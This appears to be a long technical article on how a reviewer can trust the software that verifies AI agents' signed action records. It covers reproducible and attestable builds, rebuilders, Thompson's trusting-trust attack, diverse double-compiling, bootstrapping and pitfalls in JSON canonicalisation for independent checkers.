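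File paths are another common cause of differences between builds. *Reproducing Go binaries byte-by-byte* finds `/home/ncw/go/src/github.com/ncw/rclone/rclone.go`, the source code's location on the builder's computer, inside a released copy of the program rclone. Anyone with a different user name would get a different file. Developers either build in a directory with an agreed name or tell the compiler to leave out the first part of the path. The second remedy doesn't always work. In Arch Linux's *Guidelines for reproducible Go binaries (2026)*, a contributor describes a GCC bug that puts a temporary directory in front of some paths, so the option for removing prefixes doesn't catch them. Arch has to switch off a compiler optimisation to avoid the bug.

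A build that takes every file in a folder can produce different output on two computers, because they may list the same folder in different orders. Sorting the file names first fixes this. To find builds that don't sort them, developers use disorderfs, a tool that deliberately makes the file system behave unpredictably.

Other causes of differences between builds are harder to guess. Educated Guesswork recounts that Mozilla's engineers reformatted the source code of a security library in Firefox and expected the compiled result to stay the same, but it changed because the program contained some of its own line numbers. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February that the sound files in GNOME Clocks, a desktop clock, came out with different serial numbers until a developer switched to another conversion program.

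A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The reviewer can run diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and shows where they differ, to see whether the difference is a date or a piece of the checking code. If she has compiled the checker herself, she can also use her own build. Matching hashes matter more when both sides of a dispute want to run the same file, or when the reviewer can't compile software and has to rely on someone who can.

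### Rebuilders and the three-of-five rule

A rebuilder is a person or organisation that compiles published source code again and compares the result with the file that users receive. Debian, a free Linux-based operating system, has a rebuilding service at reproduce.debian.net. When Debian first builds a package, it saves a file describing the build environment. The service recreates that environment, compiles the package, and compares the output with the file on Debian's download server. Levsen contrasts this with an older Debian test, which varies the build conditions to find causes of differing output. The older test helps developers, but only a comparison with the distributed file can show that somebody tampered with it.

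Rebuilders publish which packages they could reproduce and can issue a signed statement for each one. Levsen, who runs the Debian service, asks other people to set up their own rebuilders so that users don't have to put all their trust in one operator.

kpcyrd (2025), in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, announced a tool that lets users combine several rebuilders' statements. A user chooses which rebuilders to trust and how many of them must confirm a file before the computer installs it. Under a rule of three out of five, a bad file gets through only if at least three rebuilders vouch for it wrongly, and a good file still gets through if two are offline.

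In an invented example, each of five rebuilders has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

compared with 10% for a user who trusts one. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still against attackers, but if each rebuilder is also offline 10% of the time, the user would be unable to install anything 41% of the time. The calculation depends on independence. If all five rent servers from the same company, one intrusion there could defeat the rule. repro-threshold's documentation accordingly asks users to assume that no group large enough to meet the threshold will collude.

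The documentation calls the tool "very experimental". It includes a list of packages to trust blindly, because users can't yet run a whole system on reproducible packages alone. Participants at a 2025 meeting did not settle how many rebuilders must agree. Reproducible Builds' notes, *Distributed verification II*, say that the number depends on the software and that users must be able to set it.

A reviewer may find that nobody rebuilds the checker at all. Volunteers do this for Debian and Google does it for Go, but a checker for one of the agent-record formats may have a few dozen users, so the reviewer might have to pay a laboratory to rebuild it.

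### Debian, Go and other software in 2026

In May 2026 Debian made reproducibility a requirement. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now stops a new package from entering the next release, codenamed forky, if the package can't be reproduced, and does the same to an existing package that used to be reproducible and no longer is. The rule has gaps. Gevers added in a follow-up that there would be exceptions, and packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now. Levsen gave these figures for ordinary PCs that month:

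| Part of Debian | Packages reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| forky, the next release | 97.2% | 512 |
| trixie, the current release | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 15 |

The security figure rests on few packages, so it can move quickly.

Go has gone further, though its task is smaller. Since version 1.21, released in 2023, anyone can reproduce the Go toolchain (the compiler and its accompanying tools). Google checks this itself, but someone who distrusts Google cannot rely on that. Andrew Ayer does the same check from outside the company, as he describes in *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (Ayer, 2025). By October 2025 his service, Source Spotter, had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains since 1.21.0.

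Two difficulties from that project would also affect a rebuilt checker. Google signs the macOS versions with a private key, so outsiders can't reproduce the signature and Ayer has to remove it before comparing. Google could also have sent backdoored source code only to Source Spotter, and the rebuilt program would then match a backdoored download. Ayer publishes the hash of every source archive the service uses so that others can detect this.

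Most software is much further behind. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in July that Dietrich and colleagues had studied 12,180 popular Python releases. Two automatic tools produced byte-for-byte matches in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. When the researchers ignored differences they considered harmless, 60.2% and 78.9% of rebuilds from equivalent source counted as equivalent to the published package. A reviewer with a short Python checker can avoid the problem by reading the installed script, since Python runs the text itself. This doesn't help if the operator ships the checker inside a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. In a sample of 2,000 code repositories with instructions for building a container, Solarin got 56% to build, and only 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes to the setup.

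Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Nanni and colleagues retested 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% were still reproducible. Builds failed mainly because other software the app needed was no longer available. Disputes about an agent's actions may begin years later, so whoever keeps the record should also keep the checker, its source code and everything needed to build it.

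### Attestable builds

Some builds can't reasonably be made reproducible, and some companies won't publish their source code. In *Attestable builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) propose using hardware to certify a single build instead of asking several people to repeat it. They use an enclave, a protected part of a computer that can produce a hardware-signed report of which program it is running.

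The enclave starts from a published system image. It downloads the source code and commits to a hash of it before running any of the project's own build instructions, so those instructions can't change the hash. It then compiles the code in a sealed-off area. The hardware signs a certificate covering the system image, the source hash and the finished program, and the certificate goes into a transparency log. A reviewer who receives the program can check the certificate instead of compiling the source.

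Hugenroth and colleagues found that their prototype added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a more strongly protected sandbox. With the start-up time and the 14% slowdown, a ten-minute build would take about twelve minutes. A small checker that compiles in 20 seconds would take a little over a minute, about two-thirds of it start-up. The prototype compiled the Clang compiler without changes to Clang's source code or build scripts.

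In exchange, the reviewer has to trust the maker of the enclave, which is Amazon in the prototype's case because it runs on Amazon's Nitro system. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining attestable and reproducible builds so that nobody has to rely on one hardware company. The method also works for source code that stays secret. Calder could show its code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the certificate would tie the auditor's report to the program that the reviewer runs.

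### What rebuilding would have caught

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, shows why it matters where a rebuild starts. Attackers broke into the company's build server and added code to its updates without changing the source code. Anyone who had compiled that source on another machine would have got a different file, but outsiders didn't have the source, and investigators found the change only by examining the build machines.

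The attack on XZ Utils, a compression package used on many Linux systems, was discovered in 2024 and worked differently. Developers of such projects often generate some build files by hand and put them in a release archive, which Linux distributions compile. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that the XZ archive contained a malicious file that was missing from the public code repository. The file opened a way into servers running the remote-login program OpenSSH.

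Five honest rebuilders who started from that archive would all have produced the same backdoored program, which would have passed under a three-of-five rule. Rebuilders who started from the repository would have produced a different program, because the malicious file wasn't there. But the mismatch might not have alarmed anyone, since archives of this kind normally contain files that the repository lacks. An investigator would have had to find the malicious one among the extra files. If the attackers had put everything in the repository, rebuilds from it would also have matched the backdoored program.

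Hugenroth and colleagues believe attestable builds would have prevented or substantially limited both attacks. For XZ, that depends on the enclave fetching the code from the repository, because an enclave given the archive would correctly certify that the program was built from the archive.

To address the gap between archive and repository, Li and colleagues built VCAligner, which compares file contents to find the repository version a release came from. They tested it on 2,984 Python packages, and the usual method of relying on version labels failed for 15% of them. VCAligner also distinguishes files that exist only in the release from files whose contents somebody changed.

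A matching build shows that a program corresponds to its source code, but not that the source code is correct. If Calder's published source never compares an entry's stored hash with a newly computed one, the program will miss the altered approval even if everyone who rebuilds it gets a matching copy.

### Applying the idea to records

In a July 2026 post to the Reproducible Builds mailing list, *Reproducible verification for retained logs (RFC 8785 canonicalisation + OpenTimestamps)*, Winter (2026) suggested treating an agent's record the way rebuilders treat a program. Winter wrote that many record-keeping rules, including the EU AI Act's, make organisations keep logs but don't require that outsiders be able to verify them, which leaves outsiders trusting the party under audit.

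Colin Winter, of Markovian Protocol, proposed writing the record in a canonical form, hashing it, and storing the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain through OpenTimestamps, a free service. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the record existed by a certain time, without the operator's help. Winter said this would not prove that the record was correct.

Wheeler (2026) replied the same day that the system would have to record exactly who did the verifying, along with that person's signature. "After all, an attacker can do a build too," he wrote, adding that people should care only about records from someone they trust. This applies to every rebuilder's statement in this section, since five matching results would be worth little if Calder's staff had posted them all under different names.

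Winter agreed, and called the timestamp one of three parts. A signature shows who made a statement, and a timestamp shows when it existed. Neither stops a signer from preparing two conflicting records and timestamping both. In March, Calder could have timestamped one record approving €4,000 and another approving €40,000, then produced whichever suited it later. The third part, a published log that outsiders watch, is meant to address this.

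The comparison with software fails at an earlier step. A rebuilder produces the program again from its source code and can then compare the program in the parcel with a copy that Calder never touched. Winter's method recomputes the hash of the stored record. Nobody reproduces the record itself, because that would mean repeating what the agent did.

An agent's actions don't follow from fixed inputs the way a compiled program does. AI models often choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. The company that made the model may since have withdrawn it, and the supplier's prices and stock have changed. Running the payment step again would send another €40,000. Even if Calder had saved every input and used a model that always gave the same output, the reviewer could only confirm that the agent would have paid €40,000 after reading an approval for €40,000.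 The approval itself would still come from Calder's files, because it was one person's click in March and the amount on the screen can't be worked out from source code.

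## Trusting the compiler that builds the checker

A reviewer who compiles the hospital association's checker herself no longer depends on anyone else's compiled copy. She still depends on her compiler, which is itself a compiled program that she probably downloaded. If the compiler secretly adds an exception to every checker it compiles, her copy will contain it. Comparing her copy with those of rebuilders who used the same compiler won't reveal the exception, because all the copies will contain it and match.

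### Ken Thompson's lecture

Ken Thompson explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how such a compiler could exist without any trace in its source code. He credited the idea to an Air Force study of the Multics operating system.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. Unix's C compiler was written in C, so compiling a new version required an older compiled version. Information can pass from the old version to the new one without appearing in the source code. For example, C programmers write `\n` for the start of a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with the number 10. The compiler's source code can define the value of `\n` as `\n`, because the older compiled version already contains the 10. Somebody had to write 10 in the source code once and compile it, and could then delete it from the source.

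Thompson hid a harmful change in the same way. He added two steps to the C compiler. The first made the Unix login program accept a password he had chosen whenever the compiler compiled that program. The second inserted both steps into any new copy of the C compiler it compiled. After compiling the altered source code once, Thompson could restore the original. Anyone who then compiled the clean source code with the altered compiler got another altered compiler.

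A compiler could insert a backdoor into a checker, as Thompson's did with the login program. The reviewer might read every line of source code for the checker and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a checker that accepts Calder's disputed record.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program may be more important than trusting a statement that the program is clean. He also said he could have altered other tools that handle programs, or even a processor's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. He warned that alterations are harder to find at lower levels.

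Russ Cox, one of the designers of Go's transparency log, later asked Thompson for the original code and published it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023). The code dates from 1975 and consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. Another group at Bell Labs had copied the altered compiler and noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself, a bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided. The group eventually broke the self-copying part and ended up with a clean compiler.

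### Diverse double-compiling

In a very short 1998 posting, Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to check the first. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler turned the idea into a full procedure and proved what it can establish.

Suppose the reviewer has a compiled copy of TinyCC, a small C compiler, and its source code, also written in C. She wants to know whether the compiled copy contains anything that the source code doesn't. To check, she uses GCC as the second compiler, which Wheeler calls the "trusted" one.

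```
Claimed origin:  TinyCC source -- compiled by TinyCC ----> shipped TinyCC
Stage 1:         TinyCC source -- compiled by GCC -------> TinyCC-1
Stage 2:         TinyCC source -- compiled by TinyCC-1 --> TinyCC-2
Comparison:      Is TinyCC-2 identical to shipped TinyCC, bit for bit?
```

GCC and TinyCC translate the same source code into different machine instructions, so TinyCC-1 will almost certainly differ from the shipped file. That doesn't matter, because the reviewer never compares those two. TinyCC-1 still follows TinyCC's source code, so it should translate any program exactly as a genuine TinyCC would. When it translates TinyCC's own source code, the output should be identical to the shipped file.

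Suppose the shipped TinyCC contains an alteration like Thompson's. GCC builds TinyCC-1 from the clean source code, so the alteration doesn't get into TinyCC-1 or TinyCC-2. The shipped file still contains the alteration, so it doesn't match TinyCC-2 and the comparison fails.

Developers don't always compile a compiler with itself. They may use an older version or a different compiler, which Wheeler calls the parent. Write s_P for the parent's source code, s_A for the source code of the compiler under test, and c_T for the second compiler. The two stages are then

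stage 1 = compile(s_P, c_T)
stage 2 = compile(s_A, stage 1)

In the TinyCC example, the parent compiler's source code (s_P) is the same as the source code of the next version (s_A). When they differ, the reviewer has to read both, because an attacker could put malicious code in s_P and remove it from s_A, and someone who read only s_A would miss it.

Wheeler's main proof, which a computer program checked, shows that if the final comparison succeeds, the shipped compiler corresponds to its source code. The proof assumes that the second compiler translates the parent's source code correctly. It also assumes that the parent's source code describes a compiler that correctly translates the shipped compiler's source code. The reviewer must also trust the computers that run the two stages, the program that compares the files, and the way she obtained them.

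Another of Wheeler's proofs shows that the files will match if nothing is wrong. This proof also assumes that the shipped compiler came from the stated source code by the stated steps, and that the parent always produces the same output from the same input, as in a reproducible build. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one, or that anybody cheated.

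### Wheeler's tests

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers:

| Compiler under test | Second compiler | First comparison | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCC 0.9.22 | GCC 3.4.3 | Different | Two faults in TinyCC |
| A small Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Identical | None |
| A maliciously altered copy of that Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Different | Hidden code aimed at a login program |
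| GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's compiler, version 11.0 | Different | A library that the build did not recompile |

The altered Lisp compiler, which another researcher had written as a demonstration, passed the usual self-test by compiling the clean source code into an exact copy of itself, alteration included. Double-compiling exposed the alteration at once, and a listing of the differences showed code that checked for a login program.

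The other two mismatches had innocent causes that took a long time to find. TinyCC mishandled certain small numbers when it compiled itself, so the resulting copy chose longer instructions than a copy compiled by GCC. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, which kept whatever values were already there. GCC's build instructions were supposed to recompile the whole compiler at each stage, but they copied one library from the previous stage, so the finished compiler mixed the work of two compilers. Once Wheeler had worked around these faults, the files matched exactly.

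None of the four tests covered a compiled file that a supplier had distributed. Wheeler and a colleague wanted to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, but Fedora hadn't kept enough information about how that copy was built, so Wheeler compiled a new one for the test. A reviewer who wants to check the compiler on her own laptop may run into the same problem.

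### Why the second compiler can have flaws

If the reviewer must trust GCC in order to check TinyCC, she might seem to have gained nothing. But GCC doesn't have to be free of flaws, or even of malicious code. It only has to be free of alterations that would make TinyCC-2 match an altered TinyCC. The outcomes for different combinations are:

| Shipped TinyCC | GCC | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Match |
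| Altered | Clean | Mismatch |
| Clean | Altered, but only to affect login programs | Match |
| Altered | Altered, but only to affect login programs | Mismatch |
| Clean | Plants a self-copying alteration in TinyCC | Mismatch |
| Altered | Plants the same alteration in TinyCC | Match |

Only the last row gives false assurance. An ordinary fault in GCC might cause a mismatch and waste a week of the reviewer's time, but it is very unlikely to hide an attack. Separately written programs sometimes contain the same mistakes, but a self-copying alteration is too specific to arise twice by accident.

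An attacker could still deliberately produce the result in the last row by altering both compilers in advance. Wheeler argues that the defender has the advantage, because the attacker has to guess which compiler the defender will use. The reviewer can choose it after the attack, and she can use one that nobody else has. This compiler can be extremely slow and needs to compile only one program.

The argument is weaker if the two compilers have a common history. In Wheeler's TinyCC test, GCC was the second compiler, but it had also compiled the first TinyCC in the series that led to the copy under test. If GCC had inserted an alteration into TinyCC, both copies would have contained it and the test would have passed. The test shows that the procedure works, but it provides little evidence about whether that TinyCC was clean.

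The GCC test was better in this respect, since Intel is a separate company and would have risked a copyright case by including much of GCC's code. But both builds ran on Fedora and relied on tools outside the test, including an assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code. An alteration to any of these could have affected both builds the same way. Wheeler proposes treating such tools as part of the compiler and checking them too, which takes more source code and work.

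Like a matching rebuild, a match here does not show whether the source code openly contains unwelcome features. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015. People discovered in 2016 that an update to it was adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not normally detect those calls, but it lets people look for such things by reading source code.

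### Starting from 357 bytes

Somebody also had to compile the second compiler with an even older one. People who work on bootstrappable builds try to end this series at a program small enough for a person to read, then build everything else from source code.

Cox explains that each version of the Go compiler can be built with an earlier one, back to version 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues that an alteration could not stay hidden, because nobody has to compile the Go compiler with itself. But building version 1.4 requires a C compiler, which could have inserted an alteration.

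Guix, a free Linux-based operating system, traces its software much further back. Its developers used to start from about 250 MB of compiled tools, such as GCC and a command shell, which the Guix manual calls "next to impossible" to audit or even inspect. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) announced that more than 22,000 packages now traced back to a program of 357 bytes, about 700,000 times smaller than the earlier collection of tools.

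That program, hex0, reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes one byte for each pair of digits. For example, the digits `58` become a byte that makes an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs, fetch a stored value. Hex0's own source code is such a file, with comments that explain the instructions. Guix treats the compiled file as source code too, because someone with a table of x86 instructions can compare the two byte by byte.

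Each program then builds a slightly more capable one. In outline, the series runs

hex0 → hex1 → hex2 → M0 → cc_x86 → M2-Planet → Mes → TinyCC → GCC

M0 is a simple assembler, and cc_x86 and M2-Planet compile limited forms of C. Mes includes a C compiler that can build TinyCC. TinyCC then builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones.

In 2023 the build still relied on some programs that nobody had built this way. Janneke lists Guile, a 25 MiB program that ran the early steps, and mentions the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as a remaining problem. The method also worked only on x86 processors.

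A related project, live-bootstrap, aims to build a whole working operating system, including the kernel used at the start, from a minimal set of compiled programs. The project's parts list, *parts.rst* (Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues, version stored in June 2025), describes a tiny program that boots the computer and builds a simple kernel, both written in hex0's digits. That removes the need for Linux in the early steps. But somebody must first prepare the disk and source files on another computer, which the project's instructions described in 2024 as an unsolved problem.

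Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) show a participant assembling a smaller variant of live-bootstrap in March 2026 and planning to test the complete one, which includes Python and GCC. In June, another participant reported getting as far as TinyCC in about 15 minutes.

By August, Zakaria had brought the method to Bazel, a build tool that came out of Google (*A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*, 2026). Zakaria had made an incomplete attempt in 2024 and finished it with the help of an AI model. The build starts from the same 357 bytes and produces GCC 10.4 and Clang 22. Zakaria used the result to compile Abseil, a large C++ library, and all 236 tests passed.

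Zakaria also wrote an automatic audit that lists every program the build runs but did not build itself. It found two: the 357-byte seed and Bash, the command shell on Zakaria's computer. Bash is the weaker point because it is far too large to read by hand. The audit covers only programs that the build steps run, so it leaves out Bazel, the kernel and the processor.

Newer compilers can make the series harder to maintain. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and Cascadian describes a longer chain for the programming language Rust, in which each version needs the one before. People usually started with mrustc, a separate compiler written in C++ that could build version 1.54, and then needed 41 more builds to reach version 1.95. A newer mrustc can build version 1.90, which reduces the remaining builds to five. If a checker were written in Rust, a reviewer who wanted to start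 from the beginning would have to build a C++ compiler, then mrustc, then the chain of Rust versions.

Even if bootstrapping starts from a small program, somebody still has to read a lot of source code. Bootstrapping removes compiled files that nobody can practically read, but the source code of every later program could contain something malicious, and GCC's is enormous.

The two methods can support each other. Developers compiled Mes on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC, and later with TinyCC, and got identical files. Wheeler calls this the first publicly acknowledged use of double-compiling outside his own work, but says it adds only limited confidence because the three systems shared many components and all used GCC.

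### A checker written as a script

If the association writes its checker as a Python script, like Stone's `verify.py`, the reviewer doesn't have to compile it. But the Python interpreter that runs the script is itself a compiled program. An altered interpreter could detect this script and record, then print "verified". Wheeler notes that double-compiling can check an interpreter as well as a compiler.

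The operating system could also display the genuine script when the reviewer opens the file but pass a different one to Python. Wheeler describes the same trick with compilers, and suggests shutting the computer down and reading the file directly from its disk.

The processor is the hardest part to check. Researchers at the University of Michigan showed in 2016 that a single employee at a chip factory could plant an alteration as small as one logic gate. Chips are harder to compare than files, which anyone can check bit by bit, because even unaltered copies of a chip have small physical differences. Contracts also often prevent a chip's designers from seeing exactly what the factory puts on it.

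Gabriel Somlo has built a Linux computer around a programmable chip, whose circuits the owner sets after buying it. The manufacturer therefore knows less about what the chip will do, which makes it harder to alter the chip in a targeted way. In 2020 the computer ran at about 65 MHz, far slower than an ordinary laptop but fast enough to check three signed entries.

A reviewer with one script and one record has an easier option, which is to run the script on two different computers, such as a Windows laptop with an Intel processor and a Linux machine with an Arm processor, using Python interpreters from different projects. Both should print the same hashes and verdict. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to alter both systems so that they produce the same false result. If the checker is compiled, she can compile the source code once with GCC and once with TinyCC and run both versions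 on the record. The two program files will differ, but their output should be the same. Matching output doesn't show that either compiler is clean in general, but she only needs a correct verdict on this one record.

### Where a reviewer can stop

Cascadian's list of levels of trust begins with running a script straight from the internet with full control of the computer. It continues through checking signatures, compiling from source code and building a computer from transistors. The last entry is "I have a beach, some wood, abundant sunshine, and a lot of time". Nobody checks everything, so a reviewer has to compare the effort each further step takes with the risk it removes. The effort estimates below are rough and assume a script of a few hundred lines.

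| Step | Cost | What an attacker would still have to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Read the script and run it on her own laptop | A few hours | Her interpreter, operating system or processor |
| Run it again on a very different computer | An hour or two | Both systems, with the same effect |
| Double-compile the interpreter or its compiler | Days to months | Both compilers in the same way, or the tools and system they share |
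| Build the compiler from the 357-byte program | Days, plus any reading of source code | Source code that nobody read closely, or the system running the build |
| Use a computer like Somlo's | Weeks or months | The programmable chip |

In Calder's dispute, the reviewer can reasonably stop after the second step. Calder sells hospital equipment and has no control over Python, Windows or Intel. To cheat through any of them, it would have had to alter software that other organisations publish, target the hospital association's checker, and hope the reviewer used an affected computer. Signing a false record would have been much easier, and no check of a compiler would reveal it. Cox similarly argues that, for software in general, attackers have far easier methods than Thompson's.

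In an invented example, a reviewer puts the chance that Calder signed a false record at 10%, and the chance that someone altered the reviewer's own computer to hide it at 1 in 10,000. Spending months to remove the second risk would lower the total risk from 10.01% to 10%. She would do better to spend the time looking for a copy of the approval that Calder didn't control.

Real attacks on programmers' tools have mostly been simpler than Thompson's. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to download a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps developers built with it, and one security firm estimated that more than 4,000 apps were affected. It didn't need to copy itself into new compilers, and developers could have avoided it by getting Xcode from Apple.

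If the operator makes compilers, operating systems or processors, it could alter the reviewer's tools through an ordinary update. The reviewer should then take further precautions, and at least run the checker on a system that contains none of the operator's products.

More checking also makes sense for a program that many people will use, because an alteration in a checker that courts and regulators use everywhere could change thousands of verdicts instead of a single reviewer's. Wheeler suggests that organisations such as government agencies could double-compile important compilers and publish the hashes of the files that pass. A hospital association could pay for this once, and each reviewer would then only have to compare a hash, though she would be relying on whoever did the work.

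## Writing a second checker from the published specification

Rebuilding and double-compiling give the reviewer a faithful copy of someone else's checker, including any mistakes in it. To guard against those mistakes, she can ask a programmer who has never seen the hospital association's code to write a second checker from the format's published specification. She then runs both checkers on Calder's record.

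The second checker can be short because free libraries compute hashes and check signatures, and libraries for RFC 8785's canonical form exist in at least eight programming languages. Most of the work is finding out exactly which bytes to give them. If the specification doesn't say, the programmer has to guess, ask the format's author or look at an existing checker. The last option defeats much of the purpose of writing a second checker, because the programmer may copy the first one's mistakes.

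### One approval written six ways

Many of the 2026 formats store entries in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The hospital's approval could appear in any of these versions:

| Text of the approval | Length in bytes |
|---|---|
| `{"amount":4000,"currency":"EUR"}` | 32 |
| `{"currency":"EUR","amount":4000}` | 32 |
| `{"amount": 4000, "currency": "EUR"}` | 35 |
| `{"amount":4000.00,"currency":"EUR"}` | 35 |
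| `{"amount":4e3,"currency":"EUR"}` | 31 |
| `{"amount":"4000.00","currency":"EUR"}` | 37 |

A program that hashed these lines as they stand would get six different hashes. RFC 8785 sorts the names, deletes the spaces and writes each number the way JavaScript would, so lines two through five become identical to the first. The sixth still gets a different hash because its amount is text in quotation marks, and RFC 8785 doesn't convert text to numbers.

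*Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026) proposes a common way to compute hashes for several record formats, but lets each format decide whether to require exact decimal text for money. The programmer therefore has to read that format's rules as well as RFC 8785.

Large numbers cause a different problem. RFC 8785 assumes that programs store numbers as double-precision floating-point values, which are exact for every whole number only up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. If Calder gives the payment the reference number 9007199254740993, JavaScript rounds it down by one on reading it, while Python normally keeps every digit, so two checkers written in good faith could compute different hashes. A JavaScript checker could also miss an edit that changed the final 3 to a 2, because it reads both numbers as the same value.

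Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, proposes a record format whose checkers must reject any number that a program can't store without changing its value. Msebenzi's own software doesn't fully follow this rule yet. It rejects oversized whole numbers but still accepts numbers like `1e400`, which is too large for a floating-point value. A second checker that followed the text strictly would correctly reject a record containing such a number, while Msebenzi's would accept it.

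### Empty fields and repeated names

An approval with `"note":null` and one with no `note` field mean much the same to a person, but they have different hashes because RFC 8785 keeps the null field. Msebenzi avoids the ambiguity by telling designers of new record types to omit an optional field when it has no value.

Mih and Sokolov once tried the opposite approach, using a canonical form that removed every field that was null, an empty list or an empty object before applying RFC 8785. They withdrew it in the August version of *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026), after a survey of implementers found that only their reference implementation had the extra step. They also tested 203 existing records and found that 191 had the same canonical form without it. A programmer who had overlooked the step would have written a checker that worked on those 191 records (94%) and wrongly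 rejected the other 12.

The withdrawal of the old form complicates writing a new checker. The checker may use the old rules to verify old-form records committed before 18 August 2026, but it must refuse to verify any later record that names the old form. A reviewer with an old-form record therefore needs to store the old specification alongside the checker and its source code.

Repeated names are more dangerous than empty fields. Consider this approval:

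`{"amount":4000,"amount":40000,"currency":"EUR"}`

When a JSON record contains the same field twice, many programs keep only the last value, but some keep the first. The checker might confirm the signature for an amount of €40,000 while the program that displays the record shows €4,000, or the other way round. Msebenzi requires a checker to reject such a record before computing any hash. An ordinary JSON library makes that difficult because it passes only one of the two amounts to the checker, so Mih and Sokolov wrote a tool that reads the raw bytes.

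### What the signature and the link cover

After settling how to write an entry as bytes, the specification has to say which parts of the entry go into the signature and which into the next entry's stored hash. Farley's draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, gives different answers for the two. Write P for a receipt's contents, R for the whole receipt including its signature, J for the RFC 8785 canonical form and H for SHA-256. In the August 2026 revision,

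signature in R = Sign( J(P) )
link in the next receipt = "sha256:" ‖ hex( H( J(R) ) )

where hex means the hash written out as text. The signature covers the contents alone, and the link covers the contents and the signature together. Farley wants a receipt that somebody signs again, for example after a change of key, to produce a new link, so that the second signing shows up in the chain.

Msebenzi computes the link without the signature:

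link in the next record = "sha256:" ‖ hex( H( J(P) ) )

Here P is everything in the record except its signature. Msebenzi leaves the signature out because software may write the same signature in slightly different ways, and such harmless differences shouldn't break the chain. Either rule can work, but a programmer who applies one format's rule to the other will produce a checker that reports a broken link in every genuine chain.

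Farley's format also has an older layout with no separate contents field. In that layout the issuer signs the whole receipt except for the signature. The checker has to recognise the layout before it checks the signature, because applying the wrong rule makes a genuine signature fail.

Software can compute a hash correctly and then use it in the wrong form. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, but people usually write it as 64 letters and digits. Tom Sato ran into this problem while registering a record in a transparency log at a hackathon during the IETF's Vienna meeting. Mih and Sokolov report that the log's proof failed when the software hashed the 64 characters and succeeded when it hashed the 32 bytes. Their specification now shows both versions and marks hashing the characters as wrong.

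### The corrections to Farley's draft

Two readers found contradictions in successive revisions of Farley's draft, Acta. In revision 01, one section had the issuer sign a hash of the canonical contents, while others had it sign the contents directly. Sam Gardner noticed the conflict, and Farley corrected the text in revision 02.

Michael Msebenzi then wrote an independent checker for revision 02 and recomputed its results against fixed bytes. This turned up several more faults, which Farley acknowledged and corrected in revision 03:

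| Fault in revision 02 | What could happen to a new checker | Rule in revision 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections contradicted each other about what the issuer signs | It rejects genuine signatures | A separate rule for each of the two layouts |
| The text didn't say where the link belongs or how to treat it over the life of a chain | It looks in the wrong place or mishandles the first receipt | The link goes inside the contents, and the first receipt has none |
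| The text fixed one signature length but allowed several signature methods | It rejects a valid signature because of its length | The length depends on the method |
| The advice to reject old receipts covered audits too | It rejects every receipt older than a day | The age limit applies only to live requests |
| The text didn't explain how to order the hashes in an inclusion proof | It computes the wrong result for some list sizes | The order follows from the entry's position and the size of the list |

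The last fault is easy to miss in testing. Farley's format can commit to a list of fields and later reveal one of them, using the same kind of tree as a transparency log. Two common ways of building the tree give the same result for lists of two, four or eight fields. With five fields, the proof for the last one contains one hash under Farley's rule, but a programmer who pads the list to eight will expect three.

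Farley also removed a field that was meant to record which checker had examined a receipt. The issuer signs a receipt before anyone examines it, so nobody could fill in the field later without invalidating the signature.

Most of these faults would make a new checker too strict, and a reviewer who trusted it could wrongly accuse Calder of altering a genuine record. Farley's own checker probably wouldn't have exposed the faults, because an author can fill gaps in the text from memory. Msebenzi had only the text, as would a programmer hired for Calder's dispute.

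### Test vectors that must fail

A programmer who misreads a rule about bytes usually finds out quickly, because the new checker rejects the genuine records among the published test vectors. Genuine records can't reveal a missing check, however. A checker that never tests signatures will accept all of them, and the omission shows only when the checker also accepts a record it should reject.

Msebenzi publishes six vectors, five genuine and one altered. In the altered one, somebody changed a detail of the action after the agent's software signed it. After that change, neither the signature nor the record's separate hash of the details that identify the action matches, so a checker that compares the hash but ignores the signature will still return the right verdict on all six.

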